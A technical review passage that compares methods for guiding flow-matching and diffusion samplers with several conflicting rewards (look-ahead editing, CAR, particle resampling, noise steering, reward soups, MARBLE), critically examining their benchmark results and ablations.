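The higher cosine also did little to improve the trade-off between edit reward and fidelity reward. When Zhang and Chen plotted one against the other for a range of thresholds, the two rules followed almost the same curve. The finished pictures were also nearly equal when both rules could make their usual corrections. Look-ahead preserved the original better only when edit-first was limited to the number of corrections look-ahead had needed for the same image.

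| Test | Rule | Change in structure (lower is better) | Background PSNR (higher is better) | Match to caption in edited region (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual corrections, full benchmark | Edit-first | 0.0175 | 25.02 | 23.79 |
| Usual corrections, full benchmark | Look-ahead | 0.0176 | 25.01 | 23.79 |
| Equal limit on corrections, subset | Edit-first | 0.0138 | 26.22 | 22.10 |
| Equal limit on corrections, subset | Look-ahead | 0.0091 | 27.30 | 22.01 |

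PSNR measures how closely the pixels match the original. The fidelity threshold and its corrections therefore account for most of the method's performance, as Zhang and Chen acknowledge. Look-ahead mainly reduces the number of corrections.

With the image model FLUX.1-dev, the complete method performed well on PIE-Bench, a collection of real photographs with ten kinds of edit. Of nine methods, its whole images best matched the requested captions, with a CLIP similarity of 28.6, compared with 27.6 for the next best, ITOC. It ranked third on how well the edited region alone matched the caption. It came first on two of the five measures of how well the original was preserved, and ITOC came first on the other three.

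These caption scores come from CLIP, which also supplies the edit reward, so they may overstate how well the method works. Guidance with ImageReward, a different reward model, lowered the whole-image score from 27.2 to 26.1 on the subset, but guidance with a third reward model left it unchanged. In a study with eight people, the method had the highest rating for fidelity, 3.7 out of 5. Its rating for carrying out the requested edit was 3.3, below FlowEdit's 3.5. FlowEdit takes 7 seconds per image, compared with 186 for this method.

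The method can also edit too little. For example, it failed to turn raspberries on cupcakes into strawberries and left a black-and-white drawing largely uncoloured. Loosening the threshold allows stronger edits, but fidelity under look-ahead levelled off at about −0.5 because every step still includes the fidelity gradient.

### The same projection, and no test of realism

Zhang and Chen also tried a faster correction that is almost identical to the dynamic barrier. It uses the fidelity gradient to predict fidelity after the proposed step. If the prediction is below ε, the correction adds just enough of that gradient to raise the prediction to ε. This reduced the time per image from 186 to 139 seconds.

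To first order, Jia and How's barrier never lets the priority cost rise and usually requires it to fall, whereas the threshold lets fidelity get worse as long as some margin remains. At a fidelity of −0.04 with ε = −0.1, for example, an edit may lower fidelity by another 0.06. Gong and colleagues cover both cases with one formula by letting the required rate of decrease become negative while the protected cost is below its limit.

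Both methods rely on local gradients, so they can miss a better solution elsewhere. Gong and colleagues prove convergence for infinitely short steps, but the method can still settle at a local minimum of the priority cost.

Neither method guarantees a realistic sample, because neither condition involves the base model's density. In the earlier example, two rewards had gradients (1, 0.3) and (−1, 0.3), and the second coordinate pointed away from the data. If the first reward has priority and its required rate of increase is 0, the barrier step is about (−0.17, 0.55). This step keeps the first reward from decreasing, to first order, but moves away from the data faster than either gradient would alone.

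In the robot tests, Jia and How also kept the paths plausible by limiting the size of each update and, for deliveries, by adjusting seven control points of a smooth curve instead of all 24 waypoints. For photographs, the fidelity reward discourages large changes, but a small artefact may barely affect its value.

Moroncelli and Roveda prove that when unsafe actions are moved exactly onto the boundary of the safe set, the resulting actions have zero probability under the original model, however small the change. The theorem doesn't directly cover the dynamic barrier, which projects the direction of a step and doesn't necessarily place the sample on any boundary. An action with zero probability in this sense can still be plausible, since a path shifted by a millimetre may work just as well.

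In these experiments, choosing the most promising action and then editing it for safety worked as well as choosing only among actions that were already safe, as long as the edits were small. Both methods succeeded in 88% of runs when the robot needed only small detours around obstacles. When a tight limit on the robot's effort forced large edits, choosing among safe actions succeeded in 68% of runs and editing in 46%.

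## Can a learned correction repair the steps where rewards conflict?

Conflict-free rules and priority orders compute each step from gradients at or near the current state. Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance (CAR), a method from Yu and colleagues, instead lets the sampler finish, scores the result, and uses that score to learn better guidance for the states where the rewards conflicted. It trains an additional network and leaves the base model's weights fixed.

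### The training loop

Training alternates between generating samples and fitting the network:

1. Generate samples with the current guidance. At each intermediate state x_t, compute the conflict score and convert it to a weight w between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the total reward r(x1) of each finished sample, and record it for every state that the sample passed through.
3. Train the network V to predict r(x1) from x_t and t, with a squared-error loss that counts only states where w exceeds the threshold τ.
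4. Differentiate V with respect to x_t. The gradient ∇V, clipped if it is too long, is the learned correction for the next round.

The guidance at each state is then

(1 − w)·(g_1 + … + g_G) + w·∇V

The correction replaces part of the plain guidance instead of adding to it, despite the method's name. At w = 0 the sampler follows only plain guidance, and at w = 1 it follows only the correction.

The threshold τ affects training but not this formula. On the Gaussian benchmark, where τ is 0.5, the network never trains on states with a weight of 0.4, but the formula still replaces 40% of the plain guidance at those states with the network's output.

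In a lay summary, Yu and colleagues describe the idea as all instructions voting for the same direction, but V predicts only the total reward, so the correction doesn't count separate votes. The separate rewards matter only through w. If a user splits a single reward r into r + h and −h, the total stays the same, but w can rise to nearly 1 and switch off the plain guidance.

On the benchmark, training stops when the share of samples with a score above τ falls below a limit ε. The reward gradients at a given state and time depend only on the base model and the rewards, which don't change. So when the share falls, it must be because the sampler is passing through different states, not because the rewards now agree at states where they used to conflict.

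### Why the network predicts a number

A network could output the correction directly as a vector, but the resulting field might not be the gradient of any function. For example, the field (−y, x) drives a sample round in circles. The gradient of a single number can't do this, because the number can't keep rising all the way round a circle. When Yu and colleagues tried a vector-valued network on the Gaussian benchmark, samples still got stuck in the energy trap.

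The blended guidance doesn't keep this property. For example, the vector (1, 0) is the gradient of x, but multiplying it by a weight equal to y gives (y, 0), which is not the gradient of any function. The weight w also varies with position, so the full guidance can still circulate.

An accurate V doesn't ensure an accurate ∇V either. An error of 0.01·sin(100x) in V hardly affects the squared-error loss, but it changes the slope by up to 1.

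Yu and colleagues considered training V by bootstrapping but rejected it because it can diverge even with unlimited data. Bootstrapping, a common technique in reinforcement learning, trains a network's prediction at one state to match its own prediction at the next. Suppose a network has one parameter θ, and predicts θ at an early state and 2θ at the next. The true reward is 0, so θ should be 0. If the data contain only this transition, each round of training doubles θ, and an initial error of 0.1 exceeds 100 after ten rounds.

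If the target is the finished sample's reward, the network's errors can't affect its own targets within a round, but every training example requires a complete run of the sampler. The target is also correct only for the guidance that produced that run. Each update to the correction changes where samples end up, so earlier examples become outdated.

### How a value can lead out of a trap

The two-bump rewards on a line show how the correction might free a sample. Under plain guidance, samples that start to the right of about 3.3 move to the trap at 7, where the total reward is 1.56, while those that start to the left move to 0, where the total reward is 2. If all samples have time to settle, the exact V is 2 to the left of about 3.3 and 1.56 to the right, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, including at the trap.

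The correction can still help, because a network usually fits a smooth slope where the exact V has a cliff. Samples just to the right of 3.3 then get a push to the left, and some now reach 0. In the next round the cliff is further to the right, so the region from which samples escape can keep growing. This requires training samples on both sides of the cliff. If every run ended at 7, all targets would be the same and the network would have nothing to learn from.

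The look-ahead method of Zhang and Chen needs no training, but it evaluates a trial step only by recomputing the predicted endpoint. CAR uses finished samples, which show the actual effect of the remaining steps.

### More samples reach the right cluster, but they bunch

In the benchmark with three Gaussian clusters, the hard case has target labels [1, 0]. *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Guidance Matching, one of the comparison methods. The times below include any training time, divided across the generated samples.

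| Method at [1, 0] | Coverage | Classifier satisfaction | Time per sample | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | 71.7% | 89.56% | 0.38 ms | none |
| CAR, ε = 0.10 | 83.7% | 99.34% | 0.72 ms | 0.18 million |
| CAR, ε = 0.05 | 93.8% | 100% | 4.20 ms | 1.57 million |
| CAR, ε = 0 | 94.4% | 100% | 25.81 ms | 10.24 million |
| Guidance Matching | 84.5% | 99.99% | 2.81 ms | 10.24 million |
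| GLASS-FKS, 16 particles | 90.8% | 99.71% | 296 ms | none |

With ε = 0.05, the correction brings at least 93.8% of samples to the right cluster, compared with roughly 76% to 83% under plain guidance.

But 93.8% is well above the 86.5% that a perfect sampler would score. If all the samples arrived and they form a round Gaussian, their standard deviation is about 0.85 instead of 1. Yu and colleagues treat higher coverage as better, so they count this bunching as an improvement.

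Longer training makes the bunching worse. Between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0, coverage rose from 88.7% to 94.1% for the labels [1, 1] and from 94.6% to 96.8% for [0, 0]. A coverage of 96.8% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.76. Training to ε = 0 moved the results for these two label pairs further from those of a perfect sampler, although Yu and colleagues write that it further increases fidelity and requires far more training data.

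Guidance Matching came closest to 86.5% at [1, 0]. That doesn't prove it sampled best, since samples that miss the cluster can offset bunching among the others. Comparing the samples' mean and covariance with those of the target cluster would show whether it did.

### The average hides the cost of the hard case

Yu and colleagues report that CAR took an average of 1.65 ms per sample over three pairs of labels, compared with 0.37 ms for plain guidance and 2.91 ms for Guidance Matching. CAR met the stopping rule (ε = 0.05) without any training for [1, 1] and after only about 75,000 samples for [0, 0]. For [1, 0], where the correction matters, CAR took 11 times as long as plain guidance and about 50% longer than Guidance Matching.

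CAR's saving in data is also smaller at [1, 0]. Guidance Matching used about 19 times as many training samples as CAR on average, but only 6.5 times as many there. Guidance Matching also needs samples that satisfy all the rewards, so Yu and colleagues could test it only on this benchmark.

The small timings are not fully reliable. At [1, 1], CAR took 0.27 ms per sample and plain guidance took 0.36 ms, even though CAR computes plain guidance at every step and then does more work. Differences in implementation or batching may explain this.

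### A perfect fit can still guide too strongly

Yu and colleagues assume that the reward varies little among the finished samples that could follow from x_t, so they fit V to the expected reward instead of the value function that exact guidance needs.

In practice, a deterministic sampler produces only one finished sample from a given x_t, so the expected reward that V predicts is that sample's reward. The gradient of V therefore describes how a small change in x_t would change that reward.

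An earlier example shows the difference. The data follow a standard Gaussian and the rewards are 3x and −2x, so the reward-tilted target has a mean of 1. Plain guidance with a constant strength of 1 samples this target exactly. But the cosine is −1 everywhere, so w is at least 0.99 under all three earlier mappings, and the correction almost completely replaces plain guidance.

Let s_t = √((1 − t)² + t²), which is the standard deviation of the samples at time t. The flow carries x_t to x_t/s_t plus a constant, so a perfectly fitted V has a slope of 1/s_t. A small push at time t also grows by a factor of 1/s_t before the run ends. The total shift of the mean is

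∫ 1/((1 − t)² + t²) dt = π/2 ≈ 1.57

The learned correction therefore moves the mean 57% too far in a case where plain guidance had no error. Multiplying the correction by 2/π, about 0.64, would remove the error in this example, but the right factor depends on the data and the rewards.

*Are we really tilting?* examines a related method, flow map reward guidance, which differentiates the reward at the end of the unguided flow. CAR's network would learn that same gradient if its training samples came only from the base model. Flow map reward guidance behaves much like plug-in guidance, which overshoots the target and bunches samples, so CAR's high coverage is not surprising. The paper also cites proofs that exact reward tilting is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards, so a correction that takes little compute is unlikely to be exact in general.

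Raising the expected reward can be a reasonable aim in itself. Takakura and colleagues pursue it deliberately and prove that an ideal version of their guidance improves the reward. A sampler with this aim shouldn't be expected to reproduce the spread of the reward-tilted target, so coverage of that target's clusters is the wrong test for it.

*Q-VGM* (2026), which steers robot policies, adds a safeguard that CAR lacks. It derives the change in velocity by balancing a higher final score against a penalty for departing from the base velocity. CAR's network predicts only the final reward, so its training targets don't reflect how strong the guidance had to be to reach that reward.

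### Mazes

In the maze tests, the base model plans 48-step routes for a point robot, given the maze layout, start and goal. All of its training routes avoided the walls. Yu and colleagues added two new requirements during sampling, in four combinations: two fixed obstacles, two goals, two moving obstacles, or one fixed and one moving obstacle.

They also tested MPPI, a planner that repeatedly perturbs a route at random and averages the results, giving better routes more weight. The figures below are averages over the four combinations. A violation is a collision with a new obstacle or a missed new goal.

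| Method | Routes clear of the maze walls | Success rate | Violations per route | Time per route, without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | 38% | 23% | 1.00 | 150 ms |
| CAR | 57% | 62% | 0.33 | 168 ms |
| MPPI | 67% | 61% | 0.60 | 242 ms |
| GLASS-FKS | 68% | 100% | 0.45 | 533 ms |
| MPPI with CAR | 98% | 95% | 0.08 | 266 ms |

CAR improved safety (the share of routes clear of the walls) by 19 points and success by 38.75 points compared with plain guidance, but the gains were uneven. Success reached 79% with two fixed obstacles but only 36% with one fixed and one moving obstacle. With six fixed obstacles close together, it was 34%, compared with 12% for plain guidance.

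CAR alone is not the best planner in the table. GLASS-FKS reached the goal every time and hit the walls less often than CAR did, although it violated the new demands slightly more. More than 40% of CAR's routes still ran through a wall, even though the base model had learned only from routes that avoided walls.

Combining CAR with MPPI worked better than CAR alone in all four settings and succeeded in at least 92% of runs in each. With two fixed obstacles, MPPI alone succeeded in only 41% of runs, although none of its routes hit anything. The correction therefore seems to have helped the routes reach the goal again.

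These times do not include CAR's 10.2 minutes of training. Each CAR route takes 364 ms less than a GLASS-FKS route, so CAR saves time overall only after about 1,700 routes. In a test of 100 routes, training adds about 6 seconds per route, so CAR takes roughly 12 times as long as GLASS-FKS.

Yu and colleagues call the method "plug-and-play" on their web page, and it does leave the base model unchanged. But as described, it needs new training for each new combination of rewards, because V takes only the state and the time as inputs and its training targets come from one particular total reward. Yu and colleagues attribute the same disadvantage to fine-tuning. Retraining takes about ten minutes, which may be too long for a robot that meets a new obstacle.

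### Cubes

The robot arm results are the strongest. The base model receives 4,096 coloured points from three cameras and outputs short sequences of actions. Yu and colleagues trained it on 100 obstacle-free demonstrations per task.

| Task | Success: plain guidance | Success: GLASS-FKS | Success: CAR | Violations: plain guidance | Violations: CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking, two obstacles | 12% | 32% | 72% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
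| Stacking, two obstacles and smooth motion | 9% | 24% | 61% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Picking, two obstacles | 58% | 90% | 100% | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Picking, fixed goal | 46% | 82% | 94% | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In stacking, CAR's success varied by 8 to 10 points between random seeds, but its gains were far larger. CAR also had fewer violations, so the arm did not reach the goal by ignoring the obstacles. Yu and colleagues suggest that GLASS-FKS struggles with stacking because its samples vary too much for a task that requires precise placement.

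The learned correction may not account for all of the improvement. In the blended formula, the factor 1 − w weakens the plain guidance wherever w is high, and clipping limits the length of ∇V. CAR may therefore push the arm less than plain guidance does. Since the unguided arm stacked the cube every time, weaker guidance alone might restore much of the success. It might also reduce violations, if many came from the erratic spinning and tangled paths that plain guidance caused.

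Yu and colleagues could test this by running the sampler with the plain guidance multiplied by (1 − w) and no learned part. Weaker guidance is an unlikely explanation on the Gaussian benchmark, because without guidance only a third of the samples would reach the cluster labeled [1, 0].

Training took 20.4 minutes. After that, CAR needed 203 ms per sample, compared with 185 ms for plain guidance and 494 ms for GLASS-FKS.

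### Faces

For faces, Yu and colleagues drew 1,000 portraits from the CelebA-HQ dataset and asked for "sad" together with "angry", "happy" or "curly hair".

| Measure | FlowGrad | Plain guidance | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity similarity (higher is better) | 0.677 | 0.543 | 0.681 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.203 | 0.217 | 0.226 |
| CLIP-IQA (higher is better) | 0.495 | 0.535 | 0.543 |
| BLIP-ITM, average of both prompts (higher is better) | 0.326 | 0.525 | 0.597 |
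| VQAScore, average of both prompts (higher is better) | 0.596 | 0.751 | 0.755 |

CAR's clearest gains over plain guidance are in identity similarity and BLIP-ITM. It kept the person more recognisable and matched the prompts better, whereas a weaker edit would normally improve identity but worsen the match. CAR also matched the two prompts almost equally well, with BLIP-ITM scores of 0.592 and 0.602, while PCGrad matched "sad" better than the other prompt.

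The other results are weaker. The gain in VQAScore is smaller than the variation between seeds, and LPIPS got slightly worse. CAR's identity similarity is practically the same as FlowGrad's, though FlowGrad matched the prompts less well. Yu and colleagues also say CAR has the highest CLIP-IQA score, but GLASS-FKS scored higher, at 0.586. They note that GLASS-FKS did well in its original tests, which used a stronger base model and several reward models instead of CLIP alone.

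The network also trained on runs of 10 Euler steps, while the final runs had 100. A sample can finish in a different place with 10 steps than with 100, so V partly predicts the rewards of a coarser sampler.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that training is hard to stabilise with CLIP rewards because CLIP's score is not smooth. CAR also can't correct for artefacts that raise this score, because it is trained to match the same score. If a finished portrait scores well because of an artefact, the network learns to steer samples towards that artefact. Yu and colleagues suggest combining several rewards or replacing CLIP with a smoother reward.

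Training again took about 20 minutes, after which CAR took 11.3 seconds per face. FlowGrad needed no training but took 124.5 seconds per face. If one training run serves every portrait with the same pair of prompts, CAR takes less total time than FlowGrad once there are at least eleven portraits. For a single edit, CAR would take about ten times as long.

### The ablations leave the cause unclear

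Yu and colleagues compared plain guidance with two versions of their method. One added the learned correction everywhere at full strength, and the other was the complete method with the weight w.

Without the weight, they report small gains of 0.5 points in classifier satisfaction on the Gaussians and 5 points in success in the mazes. With it, they report gains of 9.8 points in satisfaction and 3.5 in coverage on the Gaussians, and 15 points in safety and 9 in success in the mazes. They conclude that the weight matters more than the correction.

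This comparison changes both the weighting and the total strength of the guidance. The version without the weight applies the plain guidance and the correction each at full strength, while the complete method divides the guidance between them. The unweighted version may do worse simply because its combined guidance is too strong. A fixed blend of half plain guidance and half correction would be a fairer control.

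The ablation's figures also disagree with the main results. In mazes, its two gains in success total at most 14 points, but the main results show gains of 19 to 63. For faces, LPIPS improved in the ablation by 0.014 without the weight and by 0.021 with it, but got worse in the main results. According to one caption, the unweighted correction lowered classifier satisfaction, but the text reports a rise of 0.5 points. The ablation may have used different settings, but the discrepancies make it hard to say how much each part contributes.

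In the test of thresholds from 0 to 0.8, classifier satisfaction at τ = 0 was 68.4%, lower than plain guidance achieved for any pair of labels, so this correction was worse than none. Unnecessary corrections at low-conflict states, which Yu and colleagues blame, do not fully explain this result, because w limits the correction at those states whatever the value of τ.

Training with τ = 0 also includes all the high-conflict states that a higher threshold would select. If the fitted value were reliable, adding correct examples shouldn't do so much damage. The network may have been too small, or the training too short, to fit all the states at once. Comparing V's predictions with the final rewards, separately for low- and high-conflict states, would show whether the fit had failed.

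### Adjusting guidance without training

No other group seems to have published a test of CAR. Its code is public, so the missing controls would be fairly easy to run, at least on the Gaussian benchmark.

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adjusts guidance to the degree of conflict without training a network. It edits a photograph so that a classifier changes its prediction, for example from "not smiling" to "smiling". It compares the classifier's gradient with the base velocity, not with another reward's gradient. If the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, it splits the gradient into a part that opposes the velocity and a part perpendicular to it. It then shrinks the opposing part in proportion to the conflict, and removes it once the cosine reaches −0.5.

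Suppose the base velocity is (1, 0) and the classifier's gradient is (−0.3, 0.95). The cosine between them is about −0.3, so the method removes 60% of the opposing part and leaves (−0.12, 0.95). For a gradient of (−0.8, 0.6), it removes the whole opposing part and leaves (0, 0.6). The method also limits the guidance's length to that of the base velocity.

This comparison can detect a problem that CAR's score misses. If two rewards agree perfectly but both oppose the base velocity, their conflict score is 0 and CAR uses plain guidance.

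Zeng and colleagues changed the classifier's prediction in 99.6% of smile edits on CelebA-HQ portraits. Their FID was 2.18, compared with 7.56 and 13.6 for two earlier methods that also work on a compressed representation of the image. However, their system copies the original pixels back outside the edited region, which should lower FID regardless of the guidance. They tested one classifier at a time, so the results don't show how the method would handle several rewards.

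Guidance sometimes needs to oppose the base velocity. When the sampler starts from a partly noised photograph of a smiling person, the base velocity tends to restore the smile, so an edit that removes the smile has to push the other way. Zeng and colleagues warn that removing all of the opposing guidance can leave the photograph insufficiently edited, so they shrink that guidance gradually.

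## Can several rewards be served without adding their gradients at every step?

A sampler can select among several candidates, shift the starting noise, or use models that have already learned the rewards. Most researchers developed these methods to save computation or to offer a choice of trade-offs, not to remove gradient conflict.

### Copying the most promising candidates

Particle methods carry many candidates, called particles, through the run together. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts one of them, Feynman–Kac steering, from diffusion models to flows. GLASS-FKS, which appeared in several earlier comparisons, is a version from Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *GLASS Flows*. With K particles, it works as follows:

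1. Start the K particles from independent noise.
2. Move each particle to a later time with a random step.
3. Give each particle the weight exp(r′ − r), where r and r′ are estimates of its total reward before and after the step, for example the reward at its predicted endpoint.
4. Draw K particles from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. Promising particles tend to get several copies, and poor ones disappear.
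5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until t = 1.

With random pairing, every particle has the same predicted endpoint at t = 0, so the weights along a complete path multiply to exp(r(x1)) times a constant. With enough particles, the finished samples follow the reward-tilted target, even if some intermediate estimates were poor. The weights depend only on the total reward, and the method needs no gradients, so it doesn't matter whether the rewards' gradients agree.

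Conflict between rewards still makes good candidates scarce. Suppose the base model produces a face that is both sad and happy once in a hundred samples. Eight independent samples will include no such face 92% of the time, and it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. Early selection can improve these odds, but only if the blurry predicted endpoints already show which particles are likely to produce one.

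The weights can also be very uneven. If one of eight particles has a total reward 5 points higher than each of the other seven, it gets about 95% of the weight, and most of the next eight particles will be copies of it. One early estimate that is high by chance can therefore decide the outcome. Results vary from run to run unless K is large, and the computation grows in proportion to K.

Copies are useful only if they separate again, and a deterministic flow would send them all along the same path. Earlier versions added fresh noise at every small step, which gives blurrier images for the same number of network evaluations. Holderrieth and colleagues instead use a few large random transitions. Each transition starts from fresh noise and follows a deterministic "inner" flow to a random draw of the later state. The inner flow needs no training because x_t and the inner state are both noisy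 versions of the same finished sample. A suitable weighted average of the two keeps all their information about that sample, so the pretrained network can estimate it from the average.

They tested this on the image model FLUX with eight particles. The table shows the results when ImageReward, a model of human preference, supplied the reward.

| Method | Network evaluations | ImageReward | GenEval (%) |
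|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 50 | 0.88 | 63.2 |
| Best of eight ordinary samples | 400 | 1.31 | 71.8 |
| Resampling with noise at every step | 400 | 1.19 | 63.8 |
| GLASS-FKS | 400 | 1.40 | 74.3 |

Picking the best of eight ordinary samples provides 0.43 of the 0.52 gain in ImageReward, so resampling adds relatively little here. Holderrieth and colleagues also optimised three other reward models, but always one at a time, so their results don't show what happens when rewards conflict. The tests by Yu and colleagues described earlier did combine rewards, and GLASS-FKS had mixed results in them.

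The inner flow can also go straight to t = 1 and draw finished samples that could follow from x_t. Scoring these samples with the total reward gives an estimate of the value function. This estimate includes the overlap between rewards, which a sum of separate guidance terms leaves out. In a test with one classifier as the reward, estimates made this way were more accurate than those from ordinary random sampling when both used few steps.

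Gradients can still improve a particle method. Adding ImageReward's gradient to GLASS-FKS, at a lower image resolution, raised the score from 1.45 to 1.52. With several rewards, adding their gradients would again make the sampler follow a sum of gradients that may oppose each other.

### Shifting the noise once

Lu and colleagues steer the starting noise and leave the sampler unchanged. They generate designs from random noise vectors, score them with the proxies, and fit a smooth function for each objective to predict its score directly from the noise. The gradients of these functions show which noise directions affect the scores.

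For a trade-off with weights w_a, they compute the matrix

M = Σ_{a,b} w_a·w_b·C_ab

where C_ab is the average outer product of the gradients for objectives a and b. The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions in which the weighted score changes most. Across 47 design tasks with up to 10,184 dimensions, a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. The method shifts each new noise vector along them, choosing the sign that correlates with higher scores, and runs the flow once. The stored matrices C_ab serve every trade-off.

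Noise steering performed much better than a sampler that applies guidance at every step with the same flow and proxies. Its average rank was 8.93, compared with 13.56 for per-step guidance, where lower is better. On six timed tasks, noise steering took an average of 2.2 seconds to produce 256 designs, while per-step guidance took 14.1 seconds. Noise steering also needs about 10 seconds of preparation per task, but even including this, it was slightly faster on average for the first batch.

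The gain in rank can't come from resolving conflict, because both methods follow a weighted sum of the objectives. The per-step method was also a weak baseline, ranking last of 19 entries, below the original dataset at 12.02. The difference more likely comes from the per-step method's reliance on inaccurate early endpoints.

Opposing gradients still cancel when they are taken with respect to the noise. Suppose the first objective's gradient is (1, 0.2) and the second's is (−1, 0.2) for every noise vector. With equal weights, their average is (0, 0.2), so steering doesn't move the noise along the first direction, even though each objective is five times as sensitive to that direction as to the second direction. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the average is (0.4, 0.2), and a step along it lowers the second objective.

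When the total reward is highest between the peaks of two rewards, the method can also select a direction in which shifting every sample equally doesn't help. In the earlier example on a line, "happy" and "sad" have a total reward of −x² − 9, which is highest at 0. If the data follow a standard Gaussian and the flow leaves the noise unchanged, samples on the left need to move right and samples on the right need to move left. The squared slope is large on average, so the method would count this direction as important. But the average slope is zero, and shifting every sample by γ in either direction lowers the expected total by γ².

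Lu and colleagues prove that a small enough shift raises the proxies' expected weighted score when the average slope along the chosen directions isn't zero. Larger shifts kept improving results on one engineering task, made no further difference on the architecture-search tasks and worsened results on a synthetic task. On the DTLZ family of synthetic problems, whose best designs lie far outside the data, noise steering ranked 12.40, almost the same as the original dataset's 12.43. Late guidance, including the cone rule described earlier, recovers part of the improvement that a single shift misses.

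### Making one condition depend on another

In *Z-Magic*, Deng, He and colleagues (2025) steered a face generator towards the landmark positions in one image and the identity of the person in another. The cosine between the two gradients stayed close to zero during sampling. The researchers found this surprising because both conditions apply to the same face, but unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space would also have a cosine near zero.

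Adding the two gradients assumes that the conditions are independent once x_t is known. The correct decomposition is

log p(c1, c2 | x_t) = log p(c1 | x_t) + log p(c2 | c1, x_t)

where c1 and c2 are the conditions. The second term asks how likely c2 is when c1 already holds. To approximate its gradient, Deng and colleagues take a provisional sampling step guided by c1, evaluate the gradient for c2 at the new state, and carry it back to x_t. The backward pass brings in the curvature of the first condition's score, much as full look-ahead does in photo editing.

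The angle between the two gradients then exceeded 90 degrees, so the method turned misalignment into gradient conflict. The results still improved over FreeDoM, a sampler that treats the conditions as independent. The identity distance fell from 0.740 to 0.549, the landmark distance was almost unchanged (0.195 and 0.194), and FID fell from 134 to 124. A method designed to lower the conflict score would not have made this change.

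The opposing second gradient can help by cancelling part of the first where the two overlap. In the earlier example with two identical rewards, the exact guidance was 1.52 for the first reward and 1.93 for both together. The second reward should therefore have added only about 0.40, but summing the two independently adds another 1.52.

The decomposition gives the same total in either order, but the approximation's total depends on the order. Deng and colleagues got better faces when they applied identity first and landmarks second. The order hardly mattered for a segmentation map and a text prompt about hair colour. A user could check the approximation by running both orders on a few samples, since a large difference means it is poor.

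With three or more conditions, the exact terms need higher-order derivatives. Deng and colleagues instead compute a combined gradient for every ordered pair of conditions, which gives six gradients for three conditions. They merge these using CAGrad, a training method that stays near the average gradient while improving the worst-served task, so they again face the problem of combining opposing gradients.

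### Blending separately found directions

*Sample Reward Soups* (2026) estimates gradients for rewards that software can't differentiate, such as how well an image file compresses. At each step, the method perturbs a sample 30 times, scores the results and uses the average of the perturbations, weighted by their scores, as its estimate.

The method is useful when a user wants to compare many trade-offs. For example, there might be two rewards, 50 sampling steps and ten trade-offs, including two that use a single reward each. Estimating the weighted direction separately for every trade-off takes 27,000 reward evaluations per prompt. For the first 20 steps, *Sample Reward Soups* estimates directions only in the two single-reward runs and interpolates them for the other eight runs, which reduces the total to 17,400.

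The interpolation works because all runs start from the same noise and remain close together at first. Later the method returns to separate estimates. In tests with pairs of rewards, it did about as well as the weighted sum while using 1.8 to 2.7 times fewer reward evaluations. Interpolating for all 50 steps still gave a reasonable but worse range of trade-offs.

Interpolation approximates the gradient of the weighted reward, so opposing directions cancel as they do in a plain sum. Conflict may also reduce the savings, because the runs for conflicting rewards separate sooner, which makes directions found in one run less relevant to the others.

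### Blending fine-tuned models

The idea behind these "soups" comes from fine-tuning. *Rewarded soups* (2023) fine-tunes one copy of a model for each reward and averages the copies' weights according to the user's preferences. *Diffusion Blend* also fine-tunes a copy for each reward, but it runs all the copies at every sampling step and averages the changes they would make to the sample.

The table compares the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with equal preference for two rewards, ImageReward and VILA. ImageReward serves here as a measure of how well an image matches its prompt, and VILA is an aesthetic score. The figures are averages over 25 prompts, with 32 images per prompt.

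| Method | ImageReward | VILA, rescaled | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.22 | −0.15 | 5.5 |
| Reward-gradient guidance | 0.23 | 0.23 | 121.6 |
| Particle search | 0.60 | 0.01 | 185.3 |
| Averaged model weights | 0.38 | 0.04 | 5.5 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.70 | 0.32 | 11.1 |
| Model fine-tuned for this trade-off | 0.75 | 0.34 | 5.5 |

Blending achieves about 93% of the gain in combined reward that comes from fine-tuning for this exact trade-off. Reward-gradient guidance barely improved the match to the prompt and took about eleven times as long as blending, not counting the time for fine-tuning. Blending also requires keeping every copy of the model in memory, and its sampling time grows with the number of rewards.

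Whether averaging weights works better than training on a combined reward seems to depend on the setting. In the image experiments of *Rewarded soups*, averaged weights gave better trade-offs than models trained on the weighted rewards. Those experiments used a different model and a simpler form of fine-tuning.

Averaging the changes from the fine-tuned copies is only approximate, because exact guidance uses exponentiated rewards. The error can grow when the penalty for departing from the base model is weak. Averaging would be exact if guidance followed the gradient of the expected reward, because expected rewards add up. Opposite changes from two copies also cancel in the average. The user can adjust the trade-off between rewards without retraining, but a reward first introduced during sampling has no fine-tuned copy to include.

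### Training one model on all the rewards

In *MARBLE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards at once. Three were general measures of image quality or match to the prompt, and two were specialist tests, one for legible text and the other for correct objects, counts and positions. The researchers argue that summing the rewards fails because most images are informative about only some of them. For example, a picture of a cat with no writing in it provides no useful feedback on text rendering.

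They report that under weighted summation, the update opposed at least one reward's gradient in 80% of mini-batches. They measured only five mini-batches, so this is four out of five, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to over 99%. The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and each cosine compares one reward's gradient with the combined update, not with another reward's gradient. The figure therefore isn't comparable to a sample's conflict score.

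Their remedy scores each image separately on every reward, relative to other images for the same prompt. It then computes one gradient per reward, scales each to length 1 and finds their shortest weighted average, as MGDA does. It multiplies this average by the mean length of the original gradients. The average cosine between the update and the worst-served reward's gradient rose from −0.13 to 0.37, while the average cosine across all five rewards fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

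These figures also limit how severe the conflict could have been. The lowest cosine between the shortest weighted average of unit gradients and any one of those gradients equals the average's length, here about 0.37. An equally weighted average can't be shorter than that, so the mean pairwise cosine must have been at least (5·0.37² − 1)/4, or about −0.08. On average, then, the five gradients were at worst nearly perpendicular. The opposition under weighted summation probably arose because a few long gradients dominated the sum and were mildly opposed to a shorter one.

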